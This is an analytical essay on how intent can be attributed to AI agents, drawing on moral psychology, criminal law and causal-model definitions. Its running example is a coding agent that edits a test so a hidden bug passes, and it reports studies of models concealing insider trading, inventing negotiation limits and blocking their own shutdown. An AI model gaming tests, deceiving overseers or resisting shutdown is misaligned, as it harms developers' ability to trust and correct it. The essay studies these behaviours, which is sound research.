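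A third option is to accept the narrow description and condemn the explorers for another reason, for example because they had no right to kill the fat man even as a side effect. This seems the best option for predicting what an agent will do, because the narrow description correctly predicts that the explorers would rescue him if he survived. Someone deciding how much to blame them might reasonably prefer Quinn's broader category.

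### The chairman and the environment

Ordinary speakers don't seem to distinguish intended results from merely foreseen ones the way Bratman does. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits, but in one story it will also harm the environment and in the other it will also help it. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the expected results. 82% of the people given the harm story said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those given the help story said that he had not helped it intentionally.

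Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, on a scale up to 6, people gave the agents who caused harm an average of 4.8 for blame and those who helped an average of 1.4 for praise.

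The effect has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two successful ones from 2018. In the larger, Many Labs 2, the standardised difference between the two versions was 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. But Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tested 416 Iranian students on sixteen scenarios and did not find the effect. Because the stories varied and each had only 26 students, this is better evidence about how far the effect extends than about whether the chairman result is real.

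One explanation is that people want to blame the chairman and call the harm intentional to justify doing so. But Cova notes in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* that the effect also appears in people with brain damage that dulls their emotional reactions. It also appears when there is little to blame anyone for. In one story, the side effect is a change in sales in New Jersey. Most people said that the chairperson intentionally decreased sales, but not that he or she intentionally increased them, although they assigned no more blame for the decrease than praise for the increase.

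Another explanation is that people may call the harm intentional because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, tested this by letting people blame him either way. They asked 67 people to rank four statements about the harmful version. The top choice for 52% was that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and for 21% it was that he harmed it knowingly but not intentionally and was to blame. This is strong evidence against the conversational explanation, although the wording of the question does affect the answers. When other researchers asked people to choose the most accurate of four adverbs, 86% picked "knowingly" and 1% picked "intentionally". Cova tried the same question on a story in which the harm was the chairman's means, and few people picked "intentionally" there either, so the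 question may be a poor measure.

Knobe's own explanation is that the concept of intentional action is partly evaluative. People use it to decide whom to praise and blame, and knowingly causing harm is enough for blame, whereas knowingly doing good is not enough for praise. This explanation does not fit people's answers about a woman who fills in a pond to get rid of mosquitoes, knowing and deeply regretting that it will make the local children sad. Most said that she did not make them sad intentionally. Dean Pettit and Knobe later suggested that people compare an agent's attitude with the one they would expect. Indifference is more favourable than expected towards a harm but not towards a benefit, just as a drink at 20°C is cold for coffee but not for beer.

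Their account covers the most evidence, because people are also more likely to say that the chairman *desired* to harm the environment than that he desired to help it. This makes the experiments harder to dismiss as being only about the word "intentionally". A user's report that an AI system intentionally hid a bug may reflect how bad the user thinks hidden bugs are, as well as what the system was aiming at.

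### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal courts grade wrongdoing by the state of mind behind it. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adapted, has four grades:

- Someone acts with purpose if causing the result is their conscious object.
- Someone acts with knowledge if they are aware that the result is practically certain.
- Someone acts recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
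- Someone acts negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk.

The terror bomber would kill with purpose and the strategic bomber with knowledge. English lawyers call purpose "direct intent" and some cases of knowledge "oblique intent". In the standard example of oblique intent, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He doesn't need anybody to die, but he knows the passengers will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

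English judges took decades to settle how certain such a result has to be. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their actions, whether or not they foresee them. Parliament reversed this in 1967, and juries must now use all the evidence to decide what the defendant actually foresaw or intended. In *Moloney* (1985), a man had shot his stepfather in a drunken contest over who could load and fire a shotgun faster. The Lords ruled that foresight is only evidence of intention. Lord Bridge added that a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester intends to go there, even if he only wants to escape his pursuers.

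Lord Bridge also suggested that juries ask whether death was a "natural consequence" of the action. A year later, in *Hancock and Shankland*, the Lords found this misleading because it left out probability. The Court of Appeal then proposed a stricter test in *Nedrick* (1986), which the Lords adopted with a small change in *Woollin* (1998). Under this test, a jury may not find that a defendant intended death or serious injury unless that result was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. Woollin had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface. The trial judge had used the phrase "substantial risk", which would have blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

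The *Woollin* test sets out when a jury may *not* find intention. Lawyers still disagree about whether a jury must find intention, or merely may, once it is sure that the defendant foresaw the result. Either way, English courts can avoid much of the problem of closeness. The cave explorers would gain little by claiming they intended only to move the fat man, since his death was virtually certain.

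### Ashton's requirements for algorithms

Can these categories apply to a program? Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, argues that they can if the program chooses between actions, predicts their results with some causal model of its surroundings, and prefers some states of the world to others. From the legal sources, Ashton draws up twelve requirements that a definition of intent should meet:

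- The agent is aware of the result, or could be.
- It could have acted differently.
- It acts. Planning to buy a lottery ticket is not yet intending to win the lottery.
- Its action is connected to the result as a cause. Football fans cannot intend their team to win if they believe that nothing they do affects the match.
- It foresees that the action could have this result, which excludes freak accidents.
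- A directly intended result need not be likely.
- If the agent intends an end, it also intends the necessary means.
- It can obliquely intend a side effect that is extremely likely.
- It can intend a future result of future actions only if it is committed to those actions.
- Causation and foreseeability depend on the agent's own model of the world.
- What matters is what the agent intended when it acted.
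- Intent does not depend on success.

An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target. If intent required a likely result, people could attempt crimes with impunity whenever they were unlikely to succeed. Similarly, a man who plants a fake bomb bought from undercover police, believing it is real, has the same intent as one whose bomb explodes. The requirement about means has a precedent in a 1960 case, in which a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption was held to have intended to corrupt a public official.

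Ashton's definition of oblique intent deals with unreliable plans. Let *a* be the action, *Y* the directly intended result, *X* the side effect and *P̂* the agent's own estimate of probability. The agent obliquely intends *X* if either of these holds:

$$\hat{P}(X \mid a) \approx 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \hat{P}(X \mid Y, a) \approx 1$$

Suppose the insurance bomber thinks his bomb has a 5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, so the condition on the left fails. But if the plane explodes, as he intends, they will almost certainly die, so the condition on the right holds. By contrast, the causal-model definitions of intent that Ashton reviews never count side effects as intended.

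Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is less successful. The agent must have a choice, be able to observe or infer the result, and foresee that its action could cause it. It must also aim at the result, but Ashton counts the aim as implicit if the agent had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause the result. The strategic bomber meets this condition because he could have stayed at home, and so does anyone who knowingly takes an avoidable risk. Ashton defends the condition as reflecting how courts infer aims from actions, but evidence of an aim is different from the aim itself. Without implicit aims, the definition keeps direct intent separate from oblique intent and recklessness.

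Ashton also sees an advantage in judging software rather than people, because an investigator can inspect any estimates a program makes but cannot look inside a defendant's head. However, a program trained by model-free reinforcement learning may not make such estimates.

### Judging AI by objective standards

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, and that companies could therefore escape liability wherever it depends on intent. They propose that courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for an actual intention. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would require the people who design, maintain and use the program to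 take reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin give a good reason for treating software differently from people. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about threats to prove something about the speaker's state of mind, because fear of prosecution may stop people from saying things they have a right to say. A program has no freedom of speech to protect. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers had tested it properly and installed reasonable filters, as with any other product that might be defective, rather than whether the chatbot knew the record was false.

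This works well for compensating victims, and it applies even to a program that predicts nothing. But the presumption about consequences is close to the rule in *DPP v Smith* that Parliament rejected, and it would treat a saboteur and a careless agent alike. Some offences also can't be identified without intent. Ashton's example is spoofing, where a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to mislead the market about supply or demand. Honest traders cancel orders too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that obey human laws, but to build one that never spoofs, engineers would also need some account of what it means for the agent to intend to cancel.

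Ayres and Balkin are therefore persuasive about who should pay, but their proposal doesn't replace finding out what an agent was aiming at. If an agent hid a bug as a side effect, its developer may need to give it a better objective. The problem is more serious if the agent set out to hide the bug.

Recent law has mostly followed their emphasis on people. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed, a case about a fourteen-year-old who became emotionally attached to a chatbot and later died by suicide. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) emphasises that the court looked at whether the company could have foreseen that users would become dependent, and did not need to decide what the chatbot intended. Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by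 arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it can still offer evidence about foreseeability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers should not escape liability just because an agent caused harm in a novel or obscure way.

In an earlier case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal came closer to considering a program's state of mind. Two trading programs had made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the court had to decide whether one side knew that the other was mistaken. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, because the program was deterministic. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that learned its behaviour in training.

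Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while keeping people responsible for it. The factors they propose include the system's persistence, its opacity and whether it encourages people to rely on it. Persistence is evidence of a goal, but opacity and reliance don't show what the system was trying to do, so they are better seen as reasons to hold someone liable.

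Gervais and Nay also report an experiment in which an agent had to build a web server while files and settings failed. The agent never switched to a different objective in fifty trials. This supports attributing to it the goal of a working server, but the experiment did not measure side effects. In their second experiment, a hundred simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. A false budget limit helps only if the other side believes it, so any deception was a means to a better deal rather than a side effect.

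### Whether the agent intends to hide the bug

Suppose the coding agent is virtually certain that the hidden bug will go unnoticed if the suite passes. It might be indifferent to the bug, regard it as a drawback, or want it there, as a saboteur would. It might also want the developer's approval and expect to lose it if the developer found the bug, in which case keeping the bug hidden is a means of keeping that approval.

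| The agent | Bratman's tests | Legal category, if it were a person | What people would probably say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent to the bug | Side effect | Oblique intent, or knowledge | It hid the bug intentionally, as with the chairman |
| Regards the bug as a drawback | Side effect | Oblique intent, or knowledge | Less often that it did so intentionally, as with the pond |
| Seeks approval | Intended means | Direct intent, or purpose | It hid the bug intentionally |
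| Is a saboteur | Intended end | Direct intent, or purpose | It hid the bug intentionally |

All four agents make the same edit, so an investigator has to change the circumstances to tell them apart. If hiding the bug is part of the plan, the agent is likely to look for other places where the bug might show, such as an example in the documentation that still gives the correct answer. It is also likely to resist writing an honest summary of its changes, which would conflict with the plan, while an indifferent agent can mention the edit freely. To test for tracking, the investigator could let the suite pass and then have a user report the bug. The saboteur and the approval-seeker would have a reason to dismiss the report, but the indifferent agent would not. Adding another failing test would be less informative, because all four agents want the suite to pass and would have a reason to tamper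 with that test too.

A defender of the indifferent agent could say it intended only to make the test accept the wrong answer. This raises the problem of closeness again, because accepting the wrong answer removes the only sign of the bug. If the agent leaves the user's report alone, this narrow description fits its behaviour better. But the developer has still lost the warning, and a person who made the same edit with the same foresight could not excuse themselves by saying they only wanted the suite to pass.

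The legal categories also depend on how sure the agent is. If it knows that a colleague reviews half of all test changes and would spot the bug, it should expect only a 50% chance that the bug goes unnoticed. The indifferent agent would then be reckless at most, but the saboteur would still directly intend to hide the bug. If the agent made the edit only because similar edits earned reward in training, and predicted nothing about the bug, it neither intended nor foresaw the result. Its developers might still have foreseen it, especially if they had seen the agent edit tests before.

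## Testing for intent by guaranteeing the result

To find out whether the coding agent edited the test in order to hide the bug, an investigator could ask what it would have done if the bug were certain to stay hidden anyway. If it would still have edited the test, hiding the bug was not what made the edit worthwhile. Several computer scientists have based definitions of intent on this idea. Roughly, an agent intended a result if guaranteeing that result would have left it with no reason to prefer its action to some alternative. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she would have no reason to water them.

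These definitions concern what Anscombe called the intention with which someone acts, so they don't cover plans an agent hasn't yet acted on. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that intention still has no agreed formal definition, and that a leading textbook on multi-agent systems describes trying to find one as the road to hell.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model describes a situation using variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, diverting it to a side track where it will kill one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, model this with a variable *A*, which is 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise. The equations make the five die if *A* is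 0 and the one die if *A* is 1. Some values come from outside the model, such as the weather when a walker decides whether to take an umbrella. A *setting* is one combination of these outside values. Given the setting and the agent's choice, the equations determine every other value.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds two special kinds of variable to model agents. The agent sets the decision variables and tries to maximize the expected total of the utility variables. In a graph of the model, an arrow runs from each variable to those that directly depend on it, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

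An intervention replaces one variable's equation with another, most simply a constant, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Someone who sees the test suite pass can infer that the agent probably repaired the code or edited the test, but if they forced the suite to pass, they can't infer anything about what the agent did from the result. The forced pass still affects whatever depends on it, such as the developer's approval.

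Suppose the coding agent can edit the test, repair the code or do nothing, and either change is certain to make the suite pass. A pass adds 10 to an action's value for the agent, editing subtracts 1 and repairing subtracts 4. Editing also keeps the bug hidden, which doesn't affect the value. The table gives the value of each action with no intervention, and with an intervention that guarantees one of the results of editing.

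| Action | Nothing fixed | Pass guaranteed | Concealment guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Repair the code | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If a pass is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth more than editing, so the agent intended the pass. If only concealment is guaranteed, doing nothing is still worth 0, so the agent did not intend to conceal the bug. The value of editing, in the top row, stays the same because editing already brings about both results. The test therefore depends on whether guaranteeing a result makes some alternative at least as good as editing.

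### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

This simple test fails when an agent has more than one reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, the simple test correctly implies that he intends to kill only Rufus. But suppose he gains 50 from each death. As long as he thinks he is unlikely to go to jail, he would plant the bomb even if Rufus were going to die anyway, because he would still gain from Sibella's death. He would also plant it if only Sibella were going to die anyway, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death.

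Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a set of variables that together give the agent its reason. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to some set **O′** for which

$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \mid \mathbf{O}' \leftarrow \mathbf{o}'_a)$$

and no smaller set within **O′** meets the same condition. The left side is the expected utility of the action. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative, *a′*, when an intervention gives the variables in **O′** the values that *a* would have given them. In the second version of the story, the smallest set that works contains both deaths, so Louis intends both. The requirement that the set be minimal excludes side effects. In the first version, the set of both deaths also satisfies the inequality, but Rufus's death does so alone, so Sibella's drops out.

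*REF(a)* is the reference set, the alternatives with which we compare the action. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He turns down a second job that pays the same but would please his parents rather than his girlfriend. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3 and pleasing his parents at 2, and working costs him 1. If we compare his choice with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If we compare it with the second job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

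The intention we attribute to the coding agent also depends on the reference set. Compared with doing nothing, the agent edits the test to get a pass. But repairing the code would also have produced a pass, so that can't be why the agent chose editing over repairing. If we treat effort as a variable and fix it at 1, repairing is worth 9, the same as editing, so the agent intended to save effort. Both answers seem right, because "Why did it edit the test rather than do nothing?" and "Why did it edit the test rather than repair the code?" are different questions.

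Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should often include the default action, and sometimes the morally best one. They describe someone who rescues one person rather than two because rescuing the two would ruin his new shoes. We can conclude that he intended to protect his shoes only if we compare his choice with rescuing the two. Similarly, anyone who leaves repairs out of the coding agent's reference set will miss that it was cutting corners.

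The definition so far covers only which variables an agent intends to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. For an agent to intend to *bring about* a particular value, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that the agent consider that value possible and that no other possible value have a higher expected utility. They concede that "hopes" is sometimes a better word than "intends", as when somebody buys a lottery ticket.

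Their results also depend on which variables go into the model. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. The bystander who pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, but intends his death if a single variable covers both. The problem of closeness, which arose with the cave explorers, becomes a question of how finely to divide events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use a single variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This seems reasonable, but it requires knowing how the agent sees the situation.

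### Ward and colleagues' three steps

Ward and colleagues start from the same idea and refine it in three steps.

They first apply the simple test to single results. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. The definition covers direct intent but not oblique intent, which would include destroying the car.

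Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner extend the test to actions done for several reasons. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. The three benefits form a minimal set, which excludes the newsletter.

The last step makes intent depend on the setting. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. Some signals never arrive, and a submarine that receives no signal picks a direction at random. If that direction leads into a minefield, the spy wanted this result but did not intentionally cause it.

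Formally, Ward and colleagues compare policies instead of single actions. An agent with policy *π* intentionally causes a result in some setting if the result belongs to a set of variables *Y*, the setting belongs to a collection of settings *W*, and some alternative policy *π̂* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if the variables in *Y* took the values its own policy would have given them, but only in the settings *W*. For the coding agent with a guaranteed pass, the inequality is 9 ≤ 10. Both *Y* and *W* must be minimal. If *Y* could include unnecessary variables, Alice would count as intending to get the newsletter. If *W* could include unnecessary settings, the spy would count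 as intending the result even where the submarines found the mines by luck.

The example of a robot surgeon shows how the settings work. Its patient has a brain tumour and will certainly die without an operation, which succeeds one time in ten. The robot values only survival. Guaranteeing the patient's death would not make withholding the operation more attractive, but guaranteeing survival in only those settings where the operation would have worked would make withholding it as good as operating. The robot therefore intends the patient to survive, not to die, even though death is the more likely result.

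Ward and colleagues' main objection to the 2018 definition involves a program that recommends videos and gains utility when its user watches them. The user watches any video that matches their taste or is addictive, and the program shows addictive ones. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program even more utility, but the program has no influence over this. Since the program intends to affect whether the user watches, and a sleeping viewer is the best result it considers possible, the 2018 definition implies that it intends the user to fall asleep with the app running. The definition also implies that the program does not intend ordinary watching, even though that is why it chose the addictive videos. Under the newer definition, *W* excludes the settings in which the user sleeps, because guaranteeing a result that would have happened anyway adds nothing.

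The objection is sound. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner required the best value so that surgeons would not count as intending their patients' deaths, but this requirement ties intent to what the agent would most like to happen, whether or not the agent can affect it.

### The saboteur and the approval-seeker

We now apply the definition to the other versions of the coding agent, comparing each agent's action only with doing nothing. For a saboteur who values a hidden bug at 3, editing is worth 12. Doing nothing is worth 10 if the pass is guaranteed, 3 if concealment is guaranteed, and 13 if both are. Doing nothing is at least as good as editing only when both results are guaranteed, so the definition correctly implies that the saboteur intends both.

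Suppose the agent values the hidden bug at only 0.5. With a pass guaranteed, editing is worth 9.5 and doing nothing is worth 10, so the agent would leave the test alone. It therefore intends the pass, and concealment is a welcome side effect. This result depends on editing having a downside. If it had none, the agent would edit the test even with a pass guaranteed, because concealment alone would make the edit worthwhile, and concealment would then count as intended.

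The approval-seeker is a harder case. Suppose it gets 10 if the suite passes and nobody finds the bug, and suppose a failing suite would reveal the bug. If we guarantee the pass, the bug stays hidden, so the agent earns the approval by doing nothing. If we guarantee only concealment and the agent does nothing, the suite still fails and the agent gets nothing. Because the pass is enough by itself, the pair of pass and concealment is not minimal, so concealment does not count as intended, even though the agent's plan depends on it.

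Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem with a student who studies both to get good grades and to get the job that good grades will bring. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the student doesn't count as intending to get the job. They fix this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which separates what is good about the grades from their effect on the job. For the coding agent, we could separate the pass itself from what the developer's dashboard shows. The dashboard could show a pass while a colleague who reads the raw results still finds the bug, so the agent needs both a good dashboard and a hidden bug, and concealment counts as intended. This remedy works only if the person who draws the model already suspects the right answer.

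### Causes, graphs and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove several results about their definition. The results apply to models in which the agent makes a single decision (which can be the choice of a whole policy) and each variable has its own independent source of randomness.

If an agent intentionally causes a result, its decision is an actual cause of that result in the agent's own model of the world. Actual causation refines the idea that a cause is something without which the result would not have happened. For example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but her throw is still a cause, because the bottle would have survived if she hadn't thrown and Billy still hadn't either. An agent therefore cannot intend a result that it believes would be the same whatever it did.

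An agent can intend to cause a result only if the graph has arrows leading from its decision to the result and from the result to its utility. In the original coding example, no arrow leads from the hidden bug to the agent's utility, so we can rule out an intention to hide it without any numbers. If there is such a path, *some* choice of equations and probabilities would make the result intended, but the actual ones may not. The approval-seeker's first model has a path through concealment, but concealment still failed the test.

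Everitt and colleagues had already proved the same criterion for what they call an instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent could choose how its decision affects one variable separately from how it affects everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if, under every optimal policy, this choice would change expected utility. Both concepts exclude side effects that don't affect utility. But an incentive is a feature of the task, whereas an intention belongs to an agent with a particular policy, which may not be optimal.

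Analysing incentives is useful even before anyone has built the agent. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence those opinions, perhaps by stirring up emotions that make the user more predictable. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward, as long as the predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts.

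### From behaviour to intent

We need to know the agent's utilities and its beliefs about what causes what to apply either definition, but we usually know neither for a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, called behavioural intention. An investigator fixes a result in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of results and settings would have had the same effect, the agent intended to cause the result.

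They prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every possible intervention, and it must switch to the alternative policy whenever its own is no better. The proof relies on the fact that fixing the results of a policy leaves its value unchanged. If an optimal agent switches policy after this intervention, the alternative must therefore have become at least as good, which is the condition for subjective intent. The second assumption deals with ties, where an optimal agent could otherwise keep its old policy without a reason to prefer it.

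No real system is optimal under every intervention, so the theorem describes an ideal case. Ward and colleagues argue that the more closely a system behaves like a rational agent, the more reasonable it is to infer intent this way.

The first real case is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs right, past monsters and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

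They also tested which goal the agent had learned. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to the right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. One part of the agent's network chose actions, and another estimated the value of each situation. The result was odd because the second part gave the highest value to being at the wall.

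The agents were much better at pursuing the coin when as few as 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to pursue them wherever they were.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the original agent did not intend to get the coin, because it kept running when the coin was right in front of it. They conclude that the agent with more varied training did intend to get it. They are probably right, but the experimenters moved the coin, which is closer to Bratman's test of whether an agent tracks a result. To guarantee the result, they would have had to give the agent the coin at the start. Ward and colleagues also accept that nobody can check every minimal set of results in practice, so the finding is only that the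 coin alone was not a sufficient reason for running to the end.

In *CoinRun* (2023), counting collected coins would have misleadingly suggested that a standard agent was pursuing them. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where it had been moved, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%, and the small difference could be due to the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, in a handful of short dialogues. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

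In another dialogue, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice. If the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept hinting, a useful control showing that not just any fruit made it stop. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", as expected if "monkey" was an intended means.

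### Varying one result at a time

Researchers have since used similar methods on a larger scale, though not always to test for intent. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) studied two language models in the role of an automated trader that has traded on a secret tip about a merger. A manager asks whether the trader had any non-public information. Shkolnikov told the models either that the manager knew nothing about the tip or that she already knew. A lie cannot mislead a manager who already knows, so the second version makes the result impossible instead of guaranteeing it. Like guaranteeing the result, this removes any reason to act for the sake of it.

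When the manager did not know, Gemma 4 26B leaned towards concealment by 33 percentage points more, and Qwen 3.6 27B by 13 points more. These are averages over positively framed questions, where the differences were 59 and 25 points, and negatively framed ones, where they were only 8 points and 1 point. There is good evidence that the manager's ignorance affected the models' preference, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the phrasing.

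Shkolnikov measured the models' preference between the two answers before either was selected. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so they can produce an answer that they rank lower. In a separate experiment on reporting facts from a log, about one in five sampled answers was false in the cases where random selection could produce a false answer, even though the models usually ranked the true answer higher. Single dialogues like those with GPT-4 are therefore weak evidence, because a changed answer may be due to chance.

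*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested how 15 models respond when a user asks them to make a decision about themselves, such as whether to shut down for a security update. It lowered one pressure at a time, such as how severe the consequences were for the agent or whether anyone would review its decision. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which it blocked the outcome the user wanted fell from 24% to 12%. This was the only change that reduced the cases in which agents mentioned their own fate. Four other changes reduced the cases in which they mentioned their task.

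Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent. Their results suggest that avoiding deletion drove only part of the behaviour, since half of the blocking remained. But restriction is also a loss for the agent, so the remaining cases may reflect a weaker form of the same motive. Telling the agent that somebody will restore it later, whatever it does, would be closer to the guarantee test.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of a system, so that a result is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This may be a good way to regulate developers, but it identifies what the *designers* wanted, which in the CoinRun case was for the agent to get the coin.

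### Where the behavioural test goes wrong

Ward and colleagues report a failure of their own test. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4 behaved differently when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives.

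They offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case the added sentence changed its view of the situation. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the sentence changed its goals. Either way, the intervention did more than guarantee the result. An investigator could check for this by adding a sentence that mentions C-4 without guaranteeing anything. If GPT-4 also refuses that request, its refusal is not evidence of whether it wanted the user to learn.

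Text unrelated to the current situation can strongly affect a model's choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gave a model the prompt for one decision along with part of its reasoning from a different one. Across 396 such pairs, the model assigned an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that matched the prompt.

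The investigator and the agent may also have different causal models. In the story of the nephew who accidentally runs over the uncle he was on his way to kill, an observer might know that the pedestrian was the uncle, but the nephew did not. If we used the observer's model, we would conclude that the nephew had carried out his plan. In practice, a developer might tell the coding agent that the suite will pass whatever the agent does. If the agent doesn't believe this, it will edit the test anyway, and the developer will wrongly infer that it did not care whether the suite passed.

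Researchers can try to check whether an agent has understood the guarantee. Shkolnikov varied whether concealing the tip would preserve or forfeit the trader's profits, but checks showed that the models did not reliably register the difference. An instruction to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment lost money, but Shkolnikov treated this finding as exploratory because of the checks. Without them, it would have looked like clear evidence that the models were not pursuing profit.

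We normally infer someone's goals from their actions by assuming we know roughly what they believe, or infer their beliefs by assuming we know their goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with AI systems we are often unsure of both, so many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour. Guaranteeing a result rules out some of these combinations, but only if we can assume the agent's goals and other beliefs stay the same.

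The behavioural definition may also include too much. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it can apply to any system that adapts to interventions. A thermostat leaves its own heating off if a second heater keeps the room warm, so by this definition it seems to intend a warm room. The thermostat follows the same rule in both cases and only its temperature reading differs, which could be a reason to say that its policy has not changed. The same reasoning would apply to GPT-4, which was the same program before and after the user mentioned an ambulance and only received a different prompt. If GPT-4's changed response counts as a changed policy, the thermostat's should too.

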